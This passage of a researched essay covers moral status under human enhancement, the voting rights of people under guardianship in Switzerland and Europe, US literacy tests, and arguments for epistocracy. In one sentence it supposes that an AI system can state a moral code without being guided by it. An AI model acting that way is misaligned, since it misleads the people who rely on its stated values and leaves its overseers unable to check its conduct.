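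A contributor to a discussion published by the National Humanities Center (2011) argues that enhancement might change how it is appropriate to treat unenhanced people without undermining their moral status. The contributor compares this to having children, which reduces everyone else's share of resources but does not disregard anyone's status.

These are good replies to Agar, who wanted to show that creating post-persons is wrong, but they are less reassuring to a person who declines enhancement. A benefit that outweighs her loss goes to someone else, and the respect model appeals to people because, under it, other people's gains do not settle what may be done to them. Douglas could reply that creating post-persons sacrifices nobody and only makes later sacrifices permissible, but that distinction would matter little to her if the later sacrifices were likely.

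She could avoid the risk by accepting enhancement, but she would not be free to refuse it in the way she is free to refuse a medicine, because refusing would leave her life less protected. Someone who could not get the enhancement would have the same weaker protection without having made a choice.

### Gray's argument that enhancement could lower status

Jesse Gray accepts that enhancement could change a person's moral status but thinks it would lower it. Gray expects enhanced people to control their mental states directly, perhaps through later forms of deep brain stimulation, which already treats some psychiatric and movement disorders with electrodes in the brain. They could turn down pain, fear and humiliation at will. Gray holds that the more vulnerable a being is to harm, the more protection it should have, and the higher its moral status.

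In one of Gray's cases, a patient needs an organ, and volunteers are waiting at two hospitals, only one of which will use anaesthetic. It is better to take the organ from a volunteer at that hospital, who would feel no pain. Gray compares post-persons to the anaesthetised volunteers, because post-persons could block the pain themselves. By the same reasoning, post-persons on a sinking Titanic should be the last into the lifeboats, because they would feel neither the cold nor the fear of drowning.

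The organ case shows that it is better to cause less pain, which people believe without ranking anyone's moral status. A patient under anaesthetic has the same moral status as she had that morning. Gray also mentions Jo Cameron, a woman of 71 who feels little anxiety and described childbirth as a tickle. Few people would say that Cameron deserves a lifeboat seat less than other passengers. Gray can reply that post-persons would be invulnerable in many more ways. But even a fearless passenger loses the rest of her life if she drowns, and a post-person might have more life to lose.

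Animals are a problem for the theory too. If vulnerability determines moral status, a frightened cow might have a higher status than a calm farmer. Gray replies that animals probably have much less rich inner lives, and that discovering otherwise would be a reason to treat them better. But if a richer inner life raises a being's status, post-persons might regain the status they lost through their invulnerability.

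### What cognitive disability implies

McMahan's paper is mostly about people he calls "radically cognitively limited", whose cognitive capacities and potential have never exceeded those of the most psychologically developed animals. They are a much smaller group than people with mild intellectual disabilities, who can give and respond to reasons and so count as persons on the respect model.

McMahan observes that most people would allow surgeons to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life. Nobody proposes doing this to a radically cognitively limited person, even one with lower capacities than the chimpanzee, and even to save several lives. So most people do not really believe that inviolability depends on mental capacity. Membership of the human species doesn't explain their beliefs either, because many of the same people accept abortion or research on embryos. McMahan concludes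 that they have "strong intuitions without any apparent foundation".

Supra-persons make the puzzle harder. If they would have the same status as ordinary people, and ordinary people have the same status as the radically cognitively limited, then a single status covers a range of ability more than twice as wide as the gap between humans and the highest animals. Someone who already accepts that the radically cognitively limited and ordinary people have equal status can extend it to supra-persons for the same reason. But anyone who thinks supra-persons would matter more accepts that mental capacity affects status, and must explain why it does not affect the status of disabled people now.

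McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that increasing existing capacities alone would not raise status, but thinks enhancement might produce new capacities. Supra-persons might, for example, experience another person's mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view. He finds the idea of a single threshold with humanity safely above it "too congenial to be true", though he concedes that his speculations prove nothing.

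People who decline enhancement face a choice much like the one Wikler posed about competence. They can claim equal status because they reason well enough, and hope that nobody discovers a higher standard. Or they can say that status does not depend on ability. This protects them however far others advance, but only if they say the same about people far less able than themselves.

### Equality as a relationship

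Relational egalitarians, such as the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, base equal status on how people treat one another rather than on their abilities. On this view, people are equals when nobody dominates anyone else and they deal with one another as fellow citizens. A judge and a plumber are equals because each has one vote, each can take the other to court, and neither has to bow to the other. Their minds don't have to meet some standard first. Citizens could keep up these practices however clever enhancement made some of them.

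But enhanced people might decline the relationship. Buchanan worried about this even though he thought everyone's status would stay equal. Gray recounts his comparison with card games, in which bridge players may leave out people who can play only Go Fish because they have nothing to contribute to the game. If enhanced people built an economy and a politics to which ordinary people could not contribute, ordinary people might keep their basic rights but have no part in running either. In the eighteenth century, David Hume considered a more extreme case, of rational creatures too weak ever to make humans feel their resentment. He thought humans would owe them gentle treatment but not justice.

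If equality is only an arrangement that people happen to make, the enhanced can end it and ordinary people have no complaint. Most relational egalitarians would say instead that people owe it to one another to treat each other as equals, so the enhanced would wrong ordinary people by refusing. That grievance might persuade some of the enhanced to take their side. But to force the enhanced to deal with them as equals, ordinary people would also need to have something the enhanced wanted, such as their work or their votes.

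Gray is more hopeful and expects enhanced people to control their boredom well enough to cooperate at a slower pace, as adults enjoy playing Go Fish with children. This would be kind, but adults still have authority over the children they play with, and enhanced people could likewise cooperate with ordinary people without treating them as political equals.

### Hughes on posthumans and machine minds

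James Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, proposes that the moral community admit beings who are prepared to live with humans "in rough equality" and under moral codes that each side can understand. Hughes was one of four transhumanists (advocates of enhancing humanity) whom Agar criticised in a 2010 book, and he has argued with Agar ever since. In that book, Agar argues, without relying on moral status, that radically enhanced beings would come to see their interests as separate from everyone else's, and that a power nobody else understood would threaten people's autonomy even if it meant well.

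Hughes now thinks Agar described a real danger but was wrong about its source. He argues that human enhancement is gradual, and that eyeglasses, vaccines and cochlear implants did not create a new species with interests of its own. A woman with a neural prosthesis for dementia and a gene therapy against ageing is still someone's daughter, and she votes, pays taxes and grieves. Enhanced people arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate, whereas superintelligent machines are arriving all at once, with the aims of profit-seeking companies, and even their makers do not understand them. Hughes does not rule out legal standing for machine minds, but for these reasons he would make them earn it gradually.

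*Weak transhumanism* also presents a series of moderate enhancements as a route to radical enhancement. It suggests that an enhancement is probably radical if it provokes a serious debate about moral status. Running at 100 miles an hour would also be a radical change, but nobody would have a reason to debate the runner's moral status.

Gradual change is less reassuring for someone who declines enhancement. Suppose each generation of enhanced families gained seven IQ points, about what embryo selection might offer now. No child would seem alien to her own parents, but after ten generations the enhanced would be seventy points ahead of families who had always declined. Hughes argues more convincingly that having unenhanced parents, spouses and friends gives enhanced people reasons no machine has to treat the unenhanced as equals. Those reasons would weaken if decliners came to live and marry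 apart from the enhanced.

Machine minds may also be less alien than Hughes supposes, since today's AI systems learned from human writing and can discuss moral reasons in ordinary language. But a system can state a moral code without being guided by it, and developers still have no reliable way to check whether it is.

Hughes adds that billionaires are already beings with superhuman powers and separate interests. He cites Elon Musk, who spent $44 billion on Twitter and was then allowed to do what he wanted with federal agencies. Musk gained more political influence than other people without anyone having to believe that his life was worth more than theirs.

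## Voting rights of people judged mentally incapable

Judges already decide whether adults can run their own lives, and in many countries those found incapable also lose the right to vote. They are the closest parallel to the ordinary people in Wikler's argument, because others have judged them unable to cope with the world as it is. The law has become much more favourable to them since 2006, but courts still disagree about whether a lack of ability can ever justify taking away someone's vote.

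### How guardianship takes away the vote

Guardianship removes part or all of a person's legal capacity, the law's recognition that someone can hold rights and make binding decisions. Many countries barred people under guardianship from voting. Once a judge ruled that someone could not manage their money, an official would remove them from the electoral register without anyone asking what they understood about politics.

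Switzerland still bars people from national votes if they permanently lack the capacity to make reasoned decisions and either are under general guardianship, the strictest of four kinds, or have an advance mandate in effect. An advance mandate is a document in which a person names someone to act for them if they lose that capacity. About 16,000 people are excluded, according to *Droits des personnes bénéficiant de mesures de protection* (Conseil d'État du canton de Neuchâtel, 2026). The Conseil d'État, the canton's government, wants to abolish the exclusion.

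The rule fits badly with the rest of Swiss law, which presumes that adults are capable and assesses their capacity separately for each kind of decision. Someone may be unable to manage a fortune but able to sign a lease. AvenirSocial (2024), the Swiss social workers' association, points out that guardianship exists to stop people from harming themselves, for example through bad financial decisions, but a foolish vote does not harm the voter in that way.

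Many guardianships are old. Neuchâtel had 666 general guardianships at the end of 2024, and 639 of them had been converted from orders made before 2013, when a new law required authorities to tailor each measure to the person.

People can ask for the vote back, but in Neuchâtel they must prove they are capable, which reverses the usual presumption. Researchers at the University of Fribourg found that the procedure was unclear and little known. In neighbouring Vaud, a medical certificate is enough, and the canton's official voting booklet, *Votation cantonale 30 novembre 2025* (2025), describes the process as simple. But an earlier committee report from the canton notes that capacity is hard for a doctor to establish, because a person who has trouble communicating may still understand perfectly well.

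### What the UN convention requires

The United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2006. Article 12 gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to give them the support they need to use it. Article 29 guarantees them political rights on the same basis and lists no exceptions. These rights include voting, standing for election, and having a person of their choice help them at the polling station.

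A committee of experts monitors the convention. In 2014 it published an interpretation of Article 12 that separates legal capacity from mental capacity, which is a person's skill at making decisions. Mental capacity varies from person to person and from day to day, but the committee holds that everyone has full legal capacity. On this view, no finding about someone's ability to make decisions, however careful, can justify taking away their vote.

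Governments do not have to accept this interpretation, and several have not. When they ratified the convention, Australia and Canada declared that they understood Article 12 to permit guardianship in some circumstances. The Swiss federal government concluded in 2023 that its rule conflicted with the country's international obligations. But it also thought excluding incapable people from voting could be legitimate, because some cannot form a political will of their own even with support.

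### Whether a judge may test a voter

Alajos Kiss, a Hungarian man with manic depression, came under partial guardianship in 2005. The following year he found that he could not vote in the parliamentary election, because Hungary's constitution excluded everyone under guardianship. He took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), the court accepted that a state may want voters to be capable of assessing the consequences of their decisions. But it ruled that Hungary had violated his rights, since no judge had considered whether he himself was capable of voting. The court considered the number of people affected significant, at 0.75 per cent of Hungarians of voting age, and required very weighty reasons for restricting the rights of a group that had suffered discrimination in the past.

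Hungary then replaced the automatic ban with a judge's decision in each case, which seemed to meet the Strasbourg court's requirements. The UN committee rejected that too in *Bujdosó v. Hungary* (2013), which concerned six people with intellectual disabilities who had been unable to vote in the 2010 elections. The committee found that excluding people because of a disability is discrimination even after an individual assessment. Nobody examines other citizens before they vote, so even a fair examination disadvantages disabled people if only they have to take it.

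The Strasbourg court did not follow the committee. In *Caamaño Valle v. Spain* (2021), a mother had asked a judge to extend her parental authority over her daughter, who had an intellectual disability and was about to turn 18, but to let her daughter vote. The judge interviewed the daughter, concluded that she did not understand what voting involved and that others could easily influence her, and removed her right to vote. The court found no violation, by six votes to one. Spanish judges had examined the daughter individually, and the court did not consider itself bound by the committee's reading of a different treaty.

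By then the daughter could vote anyway, because Spain had abolished the exclusion in December 2018 and restored the vote to about 100,000 people. Before that, judges were supposed to consider the right to vote separately in each case, yet the number of excluded people had risen steeply since 2000. This suggests that individual assessment can become a routine that protects few people, especially when the hearing is mainly about the person's finances.

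In 2019 Germany's Constitutional Court found a different fault, unequal treatment, in a rule that denied the vote to anyone who had a court-appointed custodian for all their affairs. German courts appoint a custodian only when a person has no other adequate help, as the Conseil d'État du canton de Neuchâtel explains. A man with severe dementia whose daughter handled his affairs would therefore have kept his vote, while an equally ill man with no family would have lost his. The court objected that the loss of the vote depended on something unrelated to the ability to vote. The ruling affected about 85,000 people, including some offenders in psychiatric hospitals whom a separate rule had excluded.

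The German court did not forbid every exclusion, so Parliament could have tried to write a more accurate test. Instead, it abolished the exclusion for both groups within months.

### Whether anyone can measure the ability to vote

The Neuchâtel government argues that it is almost impossible to say how much a voter needs to understand, since no political opinion is objectively right or wrong. This is true of opinions, but researchers can measure whether a person understands how an election works. In 2005 Paul Appelbaum, Richard Bonnie and Jason Karlawish tested whether 33 people with Alzheimer's disease understood that people would vote and that the candidate with the most votes would win, and whether they could choose between two imaginary candidates. Most people with mild Alzheimer's did well, most with severe Alzheimer's did badly, and results varied among those in between.

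A court could use an easy test to identify people who do not know what an election is. Such a test would exclude very few people, and the committee's objection that only disabled people would have to take it would still apply. A harder test would begin to exclude voters whom nobody has ever thought of placing under guardianship. American officials once used literacy tests to exclude such voters.

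### Two Swiss cantons vote on the same day

On 30 November 2025, the Swiss cantons of Zug and Vaud voted on whether to extend cantonal and local voting rights to people under general guardianship or an active advance mandate. The government and parliament of each canton recommended a yes vote. Zug accepted the change with 51.34 per cent in favour, and Vaud rejected it with 73.86 per cent against, according to the University of Fribourg's *Kantonale Volksabstimmungen vom 30. November 2025* (2025).

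Zug's voters approved a constitutional amendment on cantonal voting rights for people with disabilities by about 1,000 votes. Only five of the eleven municipalities accepted it, and support was strongest in the city of Zug, at 56.15 per cent (Kanton Zug's *Änderung der Kantonsverfassung (KV) betreffend Kantonales Wahlrecht für Menschen mit Beeinträchtigungen* (2025)). Fewer people stood to gain the vote than made up the margin. Seven adults were under general guardianship, and the authorities had activated 175 advance mandates since 2013 (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zug's *Änderung der Kantonsverfassung betreffend kantonales Stimm- und Wahlrecht für Menschen mit Beeinträchtigungen* (2025)).

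In Vaud, the government expected the change to affect a few hundred people, while opponents put the number at about 1,400. They argued that voters must be able to understand what is at stake and form their own opinion, and that a court had already found these people unable to do so. They preferred to make it easier for individuals to get the vote back. Vaud's parliament had approved the change by 71 votes to 62, a narrower majority than the 43 to 30 in Zug.

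The wording on the ballot may explain part of the difference. Zug asked its citizens about voting rights for "people with impairments". Vaud asked about people under general guardianship "because of a lasting incapacity of judgement", a phrase that comes close to giving a reason to vote no. But the two cantons differ in many other ways, and nobody has separated the effect of the wording from those differences. On the same day, Vaud's voters also refused to give long-settled foreigners the cantonal vote, though by a smaller majority, 64.79 per cent.

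Geneva gave people judged mentally incapable the vote in 2020, and Appenzell Innerrhoden and Glarus did so before Zug. Neuchâtel's citizens will decide on 6 June 2027, after their parliament approved the change by 51 votes to 43 (La Télé's *Neuchâtel : vote sur le droit de vote des personnes sous curatelle* (2026)). In October 2026 the federal government opened a consultation on a plan to give every adult citizen political rights in national matters (La Télé's *Handicap : vers des droits politiques égaux pour toutes et tous* (2026)). This plan also needs a referendum, so people in Vaud will vote on the question again.

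### The position in Europe and the United States

According to the government of the Swiss canton of Zug, 14 of the European Union's 27 members no longer exclude disabled people from voting, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Sweden. Britain does not exclude them either. Seven EU members still remove the right to vote automatically when a court orders a protective measure such as guardianship: Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, Greece, Malta, Poland and Romania. Others, like Hungary, leave the decision to a judge.

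The United States signed the UN convention but never ratified it, and each state makes its own rules. In about three-quarters of the states, people can still lose the vote because of mental incapacity. Some exclude everyone under guardianship or everyone a court has declared incompetent, and others require a specific finding about voting.

Maine used to bar people under guardianship because of mental illness from voting, and its voters twice refused to repeal the ban. Three women challenged it, and a federal court struck it down in *Doe v. Rowe* (2001). The court suggested that a person is competent to vote if she understands the nature and effect of voting and can make a choice, the standard that Appelbaum and his colleagues later turned into questions. California now requires even less. A judge there may take away a person's vote only on clear and convincing evidence that she cannot communicate,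 even with help, a desire to take part in voting. The rule does not require anyone to show that they would vote well.

### How supported decision-making works

The UN convention's alternative to guardianship is supported decision-making. Suppose a woman with an intellectual disability wants to vote in a referendum on rents.

1. She chooses someone she trusts, such as a sister or a friend, and says what she wants help with. Some laws provide a written agreement for this.
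2. The supporter finds the official information and puts it into a form she can use, perhaps a page of short sentences with pictures.
3. They talk about what would change for her and for others under each outcome. The supporter asks her to explain it back in her own words, to find out what is still unclear.
4. She decides. The supporter may disagree but has no power to overrule her.
5. If she cannot read or mark the ballot, the supporter does it on her instructions.

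A person who makes a supported decision-making agreement can dismiss her supporter at any time, and some schemes add a second person to check that the supporter is not making decisions for her. In 2015, Texas passed the first American law recognising these agreements, and many other states have followed.

Research on the results of supported decision-making is encouraging but limited. Nina Kohn, Jeremy Blumenthal and Amy Campbell reviewed the evidence in 2013 and found very little on how the method worked in practice, or on whether supporters were quietly making the decisions themselves. A pilot in Massachusetts soon afterwards followed nine adults with disabilities. Evaluators reported that the participants became more confident and took more part in decisions, and found no sign that supporters had exploited them. But the sample was tiny, and all nine had relatives or carers willing to help.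 People without such help are more likely to end up with a court-appointed guardian, so the pilot could not show how well the method works for those who most need an alternative.

### Manipulation and proxy voting

Opponents in Zug and Vaud worried most that somebody else would cast these votes. A care worker could fill in the postal ballots of a whole ward. More subtly, a son could explain a referendum to his mother so one-sidedly that he effectively decided her vote. Supporters of the change in Vaud replied that the people affected usually have others around them, which makes abuse less likely. This reply is weak because the people around a voter also have the best opportunity to influence her.

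Swiss criminal law already punishes anyone who threatens or bribes a voter, votes without the right to do so, or systematically collects and fills in other people's ballots. These laws would cover a care worker who systematically filled in residents' ballots. They would not cover a son who pressured a parent to vote his way, but they don't cover a domineering husband either, and nobody proposes to take away his wife's vote. The state does not inquire into why people vote as they do. To punish undue influence on incapable voters alone, it would have to decide when ordinary persuasion becomes illegitimate, which the government of the canton of Neuchâtel (the Conseil d'État) considers unworkable.

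Some people, such as those in a coma, have no political wishes that anyone can discover. A supporter who fills in a ballot for such a person gains a second vote, because the person has made no decision for the supporter to carry out. Swiss law does not let guardians vote for the people in their care. Giving everyone the right to vote doesn't change that, so the ballots of people who cannot express a choice should go unused if the law is enforced.

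Even widespread abuse would have a small effect, because the 16,000 excluded people are about 0.3 per cent of the Swiss electorate and many of them would never vote. Opponents are right, though, that small numbers can matter in a close result. On the day of the Zug referendum, 50.07 per cent of voters in Geneva rejected a plan for subsidised dental care, and a few hundred ballots could have reversed the result. But excluding all 16,000 people because some might be manipulated denies every one of them a say.

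### How a group without power won the vote

People under guardianship cannot strike, withhold much tax or threaten anyone, and they have little money for campaigning. In Vaud, the *Liste des donateurs* (2026) of the disability organisation Forum Handicap Vaud shows declared donations totalling 3,200 Swiss francs for the referendum. They also could not vote for politicians who promised to help them, so other people had to act on their behalf.

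Families and disability organisations usually began the campaigns for reform. In Spain, a mother brought a case and lost in every court. But organisations of disabled people and their relatives persuaded the politicians, and the lower house passed the reform unanimously. In Germany, disability organisations backed the people who challenged the law. Courts mattered most where politicians or voters had refused to change the law, as in Maine.

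The UN committee cannot compel a state to act, but its opinions gave the campaigners an argument that officials had to answer. In 2022 the committee told Switzerland to repeal its voting exclusions, and observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe recommended a change in 2024. The governments of Zug, Vaud and Neuchâtel all cited the convention when they asked for reform, though it did not persuade the voters in Vaud.

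People in the majority may also have voted yes because they or their parents could one day be in the excluded group. In Zug, active advance mandates far outnumbered general guardianships, and ordinary adults sign these mandates to prepare for dementia or a stroke.

### What unenhanced people could take from this

Unenhanced people's right to vote would be safer under the UN committee's rule than under the Strasbourg court's. If enhanced legislators wrote laws that ordinary voters could not follow, a judge who examined an ordinary woman individually and fairly might conclude that she did not understand what she was voting on. The Strasbourg court would have grounds to accept that conclusion. Under the committee's rule, her level of understanding would not matter, and the state would owe her help instead. If that help came from an enhanced friend or an AI system, she would face the problem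 Kohn and her colleagues raised, of a supporter who understands so much more than she does that she cannot tell advice from control.

Whether the convention would cover her is uncertain. It protects people whose long-term impairments, combined with barriers around them, can keep them from taking part in society equally. If society came to assume enhanced memory, ordinary memory might count as an impairment. A government could answer that she is healthy, or that she could remove the barrier by accepting enhancement. The second answer would be hard to reconcile with the convention, which does not make anyone's rights depend on accepting treatment.

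The political comparison is much less favourable to the decliner. In these cases, the more able majority was extending rights to a very small group and giving up almost nothing. Decliners might be a fifth of the electorate and vote against things the enhanced wanted, as ordinary borrowers would vote against the hundred-clause loan. Enhanced people would also have less reason to imagine themselves in the decliners' place, since anyone can develop dementia but declining an implant is a choice. Sympathy was not always enough even when the majority had little to lose. In Vaud, nearly three-quarters of voters rejected a change that would have added at most about 1,400 people to the register.

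## Literacy tests and the removal of votes on grounds of competence

Judges who take away the vote under guardianship assess one person at a time. From 1890, officials in the southern United States also claimed to be testing competence when they took the vote from most of the Black population. Their literacy tests required people who wanted to register as voters to read, write or explain a text to an official's satisfaction. The tests did not mention race, because the Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to deny the vote on account of it. But the politicians who introduced them meant to stop Black citizens from voting, and they largely succeeded until 1965.

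### How Louisiana removed its Black voters

In *United States v. State of Louisiana* (1963), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana traced the origins of the state's tests. Black men gained the vote there in 1868, after the Civil War, and by 1888 they slightly outnumbered white men on the register. White Democrats had recovered the state government in 1877, partly by force, but they often disagreed, and Black voters could then decide the result. After a bitter election in 1896, the governor asked the legislature to call a constitutional convention. The convention's president reminded the delegates that their plan let white men vote and stopped Black men, and asked, "isn't that what we came here for?"

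Louisiana's constitution of 1898 set an education test, which required applicants to fill in the registration form without help, and a property test of $300. These rules also threatened the voting rights of many white men, since 40 per cent of the state's registered voters could not read. The delegates therefore added a "grandfather clause", which excused anyone who had had the right to vote on or before 1 January 1867, along with his sons and grandsons. No Black man in Louisiana had gained that right by that date. The state then made everyone register again.

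| Date | Registered Black voters in Louisiana | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| January 1897 | 130,344 | None yet |
| March 1900 | 5,320 | New constitution |
| 1910 | 730 | Same rules in force |
| 1944 | 1,029 | Supreme Court ends whites-only primaries |
| 1956 | 161,410 | Twelve years of open primaries |

Between 1897 and 1900, Black registration fell by 96 per cent and white registration by 24 per cent.

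Jones and Walsh (2024) find that white southerners first used political manipulation and illegal methods, which reduced Black turnout more than the poll taxes and literacy tests that followed. Louisiana's full voter register in 1897 is consistent with this finding, because armed men could keep a registered voter at home and officials could miscount his ballot.

### What happened in the registrar's office

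The Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's grandfather clause in 1915, so Louisiana had to replace its own. In 1921 it adopted Mississippi's "understanding clause", which required applicants to give a "reasonable interpretation" of any section of the state or federal constitution. Delegates to Louisiana's 1898 constitutional convention had rejected this clause as fraudulent. Registrars hardly used it for thirty years, because the Democratic Party allowed only white voters in its primaries, and the winner of the primary always won the election. After the Supreme Court ended that practice and Black registration recovered, registrars in at least 21 parishes (Louisiana's counties) began using the test.

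Louisiana registrars decided whether to test an applicant at all, which passage of the state constitution to use and whether the answer was good enough. Most tests were oral and left no record. The constitution had 443 sections, some about freedom of speech and others about taxes on railway rolling stock. One white applicant passed by writing "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH", while a Black applicant who correctly explained the rolling stock clause failed. The District Court noted that a registrar could fail eight Black schoolteachers and pass eight illiterate white people.

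White activists challenged the registrations of Black voters, who then had to register again and take the test. The activists did not challenge white voters whose forms had the same mistakes, so most white voters never faced the test. Black registration in the 21 parishes fell from 25,361 to 10,351 by August 1962.

Officials justified all this in terms of ability. William Shaw, counsel to the legislature's segregation committee, told registrars that the test measured "native intelligence and not 'book learning'", and that most white people had this intelligence and most Black people did not.

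A poll tax, which people had to pay before they could vote, required less discretion from officials. It was never more than two dollars, but sharecroppers had little cash. They often had to pay six to nine months before the election and show the receipt when they registered. In some states the tax accumulated, so a man who had skipped several years owed for all of them.

### From Williams v. Mississippi to the Voting Rights Act

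For decades the Supreme Court looked mainly at the wording of these laws. In *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898), Henry Williams, a Black man convicted of murder, objected that Mississippi's voting rules had kept Black people off the jury rolls. The court rejected his appeal because the rules did not mention race and he had shown only that officials could abuse them, not that they had. vLex's *Literacy Test* shows the same distinction in later cases. In 1949 the court affirmed a ruling against an Alabama test that gave registrars almost unlimited discretion, but in *Lassiter v. Northampton County Board of Elections* (1959) it unanimously upheld a plain reading and writing test in North Carolina. In a passage that Oxford University Press reprints, the court accepted that "illiterate people may be intelligent voters", but it let states require literacy because newspapers and books carried so much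 campaign debate.

The Supreme Court condemned Louisiana's interpretation test in *Louisiana v. United States* (1965), calling it "not a test but a trap". Five months later Congress passed the Voting Rights Act, which suspended literacy tests across most of the South and let the federal government send examiners to register voters. Congress extended the suspension to the whole country in 1970 and made it permanent in 1975. A constitutional amendment ended poll taxes in federal elections in 1964, and a Supreme Court ruling ended them in state elections in 1966.

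Before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, fewer than 8 per cent of Black adults in Mississippi were registered to vote. By 1967 the Black registration rate was above 50 per cent in every southern state, according to *Valuing the Vote* (2012), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

The ban on literacy tests still stands in late 2026, but the Supreme Court has weakened much of the rest of the Voting Rights Act. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), it ended the requirement that states with a record of discrimination get federal approval before changing their election rules. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), it struck down a map that gave Louisiana a second congressional district with a Black majority. JURIST's *Divided Supreme Court affirms Louisiana gerrymander ruling* (2026) reports that the 6–3 decision makes it much harder to challenge district maps as racially discriminatory.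 Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that states can now "systematically dilute minority citizens' voting power", as NOTUS reported. Wang's *The Supreme Court has left limited alternatives for protecting minority voting rights* (2026) counts state voting rights acts among the few protections left.

The *Callais* decision has already affected other states. In August an appeals court ordered reconsideration of a case that Black voters in Georgia had won (Rice, in *Citing Callais, appeals court overturns Black voters’ redistricting win in Georgia*). An election lawyer quoted by Schoenherr (2026), in *WashU Expert*, thinks November's midterm results may have softened the immediate effect but not the long-term one. Everyone in these cases can still cast a ballot, but a legislature can keep a minority's voters from electing anyone they want by spreading them across several districts.

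### What a lost vote costs

*Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Suresh Naidu, 2012) compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders between 1870 and 1920. The neighbours had similar land, crops and racial attitudes, but their states adopted poll taxes and literacy tests at different times. If turnout fell on only one side of the border after a new law, the law was probably the cause.

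Each poll tax or literacy test reduced total turnout by 8 to 12 per cent in presidential elections and by 20 to 22 per cent in elections for governor. The number of teachers per child fell by 10 to 23 per cent in Black schools and did not change significantly in white ones. Black families moved away, reducing the Black population by about 4 per cent, yet farmland rose in value by about 3.5 per cent. Naidu uses an economic model to estimate from these changes that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15 per cent of a year's income while landowners gained 12 per cent.

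The findings on turnout and teachers are more secure than the income estimates, which depend on the model's assumptions. As a check, Naidu compared border counties with neighbours in their own state, where the law was the same, and the effects disappeared. But states that restricted voting often passed segregation laws in the same years, so a comparison across state borders cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

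In *Valuing the Vote*, Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington (2012) studied what happened when Black southerners got the vote back. The Voting Rights Act ended literacy tests in seven southern states, and the other four had none. Ending the tests should have mattered most in counties with many Black residents, so they asked whether state money shifted towards those counties more in the seven states than in the other four.

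After the Voting Rights Act of 1965 ended literacy tests in seven states, state money shifted towards counties with larger Black populations. Over about twenty years, each additional percentage point of Black population brought a county 0.43 per cent more state money per head than it would have in the comparison states. The average county in the seven states was 29 per cent Black, which gives an increase of about 12.4 per cent. The estimate rose when Cascio and Washington allowed for child poverty, and Salon (2015) later reported their figure as 16.4 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of state transfers went to education. The two groups of states had followed similar trends before the act, which makes it more likely that the end of the tests caused the difference.

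Black southerners obtained this money when the South had no Black governors and few Black legislators. White politicians provided it because they now needed Black votes. George Wallace of Alabama promised "segregation forever" when he became governor in 1963. By the 1970s the vote had given Black citizens bargaining power even with him, and he was crowning a Black homecoming queen at the state university.

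### The case for giving knowledgeable people more votes

Southern registrars did not measure knowledge, so their record cannot settle whether a state may give more votes to people who know more. John Stuart Mill thought a state should. In *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* (1859), he suggested that if an unskilled labourer had one vote, a skilled one should have two, a foreman perhaps three, and a lawyer or doctor five or six. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he added that anyone, however poor, should be able to earn extra votes by passing an examination, and that educated voters must never have enough votes to legislate for their own class. He objected to giving extra votes for wealth. Britain had a limited version of his plan until 1948, when Parliament abolished the separate constituencies in which university graduates cast a second vote.

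The philosopher Jason Brennan revived the idea of tying the vote to competence in *Against Democracy* (2016). He compares the electorate to a jury, because both can impose serious consequences on people who did not agree to them. A defendant could rightly reject the verdict of jurors who had ignored the evidence. Brennan concludes that citizens have a right to competent decisions, and that democracy often violates this right.

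He doesn't think ignorant voters are stupid. Suppose electing the better candidate would be worth $10,000 to a voter, and her ballot has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Studying the candidates to choose the right one is then worth a tenth of a cent to her, so she has little reason to do it.

Brennan considers several forms of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. A state could require voters to pass an exam, give extra votes to those who do well, or let a council of people who have passed a demanding test veto legislation. It could also let everyone vote and take a short quiz, then have statisticians estimate how the same public would have voted if fully informed. He would judge these systems by their results, but no modern country has tried them, so nobody knows whether they would govern better.

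### Why knowing better may not be enough

David Estlund, the philosopher who coined the word "epistocracy", accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), however, he denies that this gives them a right to rule. A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to order him to eat it. Estlund argues that political power is legitimate only if its justification is acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people will disagree about who is wise.

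Brennan replies that Estlund has misplaced the burden of justification. An epistocrat need not claim that knowledge entitles anyone to rule, only that ignorance disqualifies people from ruling others. Voters also exercise power over their neighbours, who could ask what gives an ignorant majority the right to command them.

This is a good answer to Estlund's doctor example, and it supports a minimum standard better than it supports Mill's proposal to give a lawyer six votes. But Wikler's argument applies to a minimum standard, since ordinary voters could fall below it just because public policy had become more complicated.

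Estlund also worries that educated voters would share biases that nobody has yet identified. Brennan replies that statisticians could adjust for race, income and sex, and that most people vote for what they believe is good for the country rather than for themselves. Even if voters do this, politicians still have a reason to spend money where the votes are. Cascio and Washington found that they did, and in the border counties Naidu studied, Black schools lost teachers while white schools did not.

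The hundred-clause loan shows what weighted votes could do to people who decline enhancement. It made each enhanced borrower $560 better off and each ordinary borrower $2,450 worse off. Suppose 30 enhanced and 70 ordinary citizens vote on whether to make it the only legal loan, and everyone votes for their own interest. With equal votes, it loses by 70 to 30. If each enhanced citizen has three votes, it wins by 90 to 70, even though the total losses are about ten times the total gains and the ordinary voters understand what the change would do to them.

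Statisticians could prevent this by fixing ordinary citizens' share of the total at 70 per cent and giving extra weight to knowledge only within each group. But enhanced voters would then have no more influence over ordinary ones than they have now, and the weighting was meant to give them more.

### Whether an honest test would be fair

Louisiana proposed a more objective test in 1962. Each applicant drew one of ten cards and had to answer four of the card's six multiple-choice questions correctly. The Supreme Court upheld an order postponing the test in 21 parishes until every voter there had registered again, because white voters were already registered and would never have had to take it. The Court did not rule on whether the test was constitutional.

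In *Gaston County v. United States* (1969), the US Supreme Court refused to let a North Carolina county bring back its literacy test, even though the county promised to run it fairly. The county had given its Black residents worse schools, so even an impartial test would put them at a disadvantage. Children whose parents declined enhancement for them could make a similar complaint.

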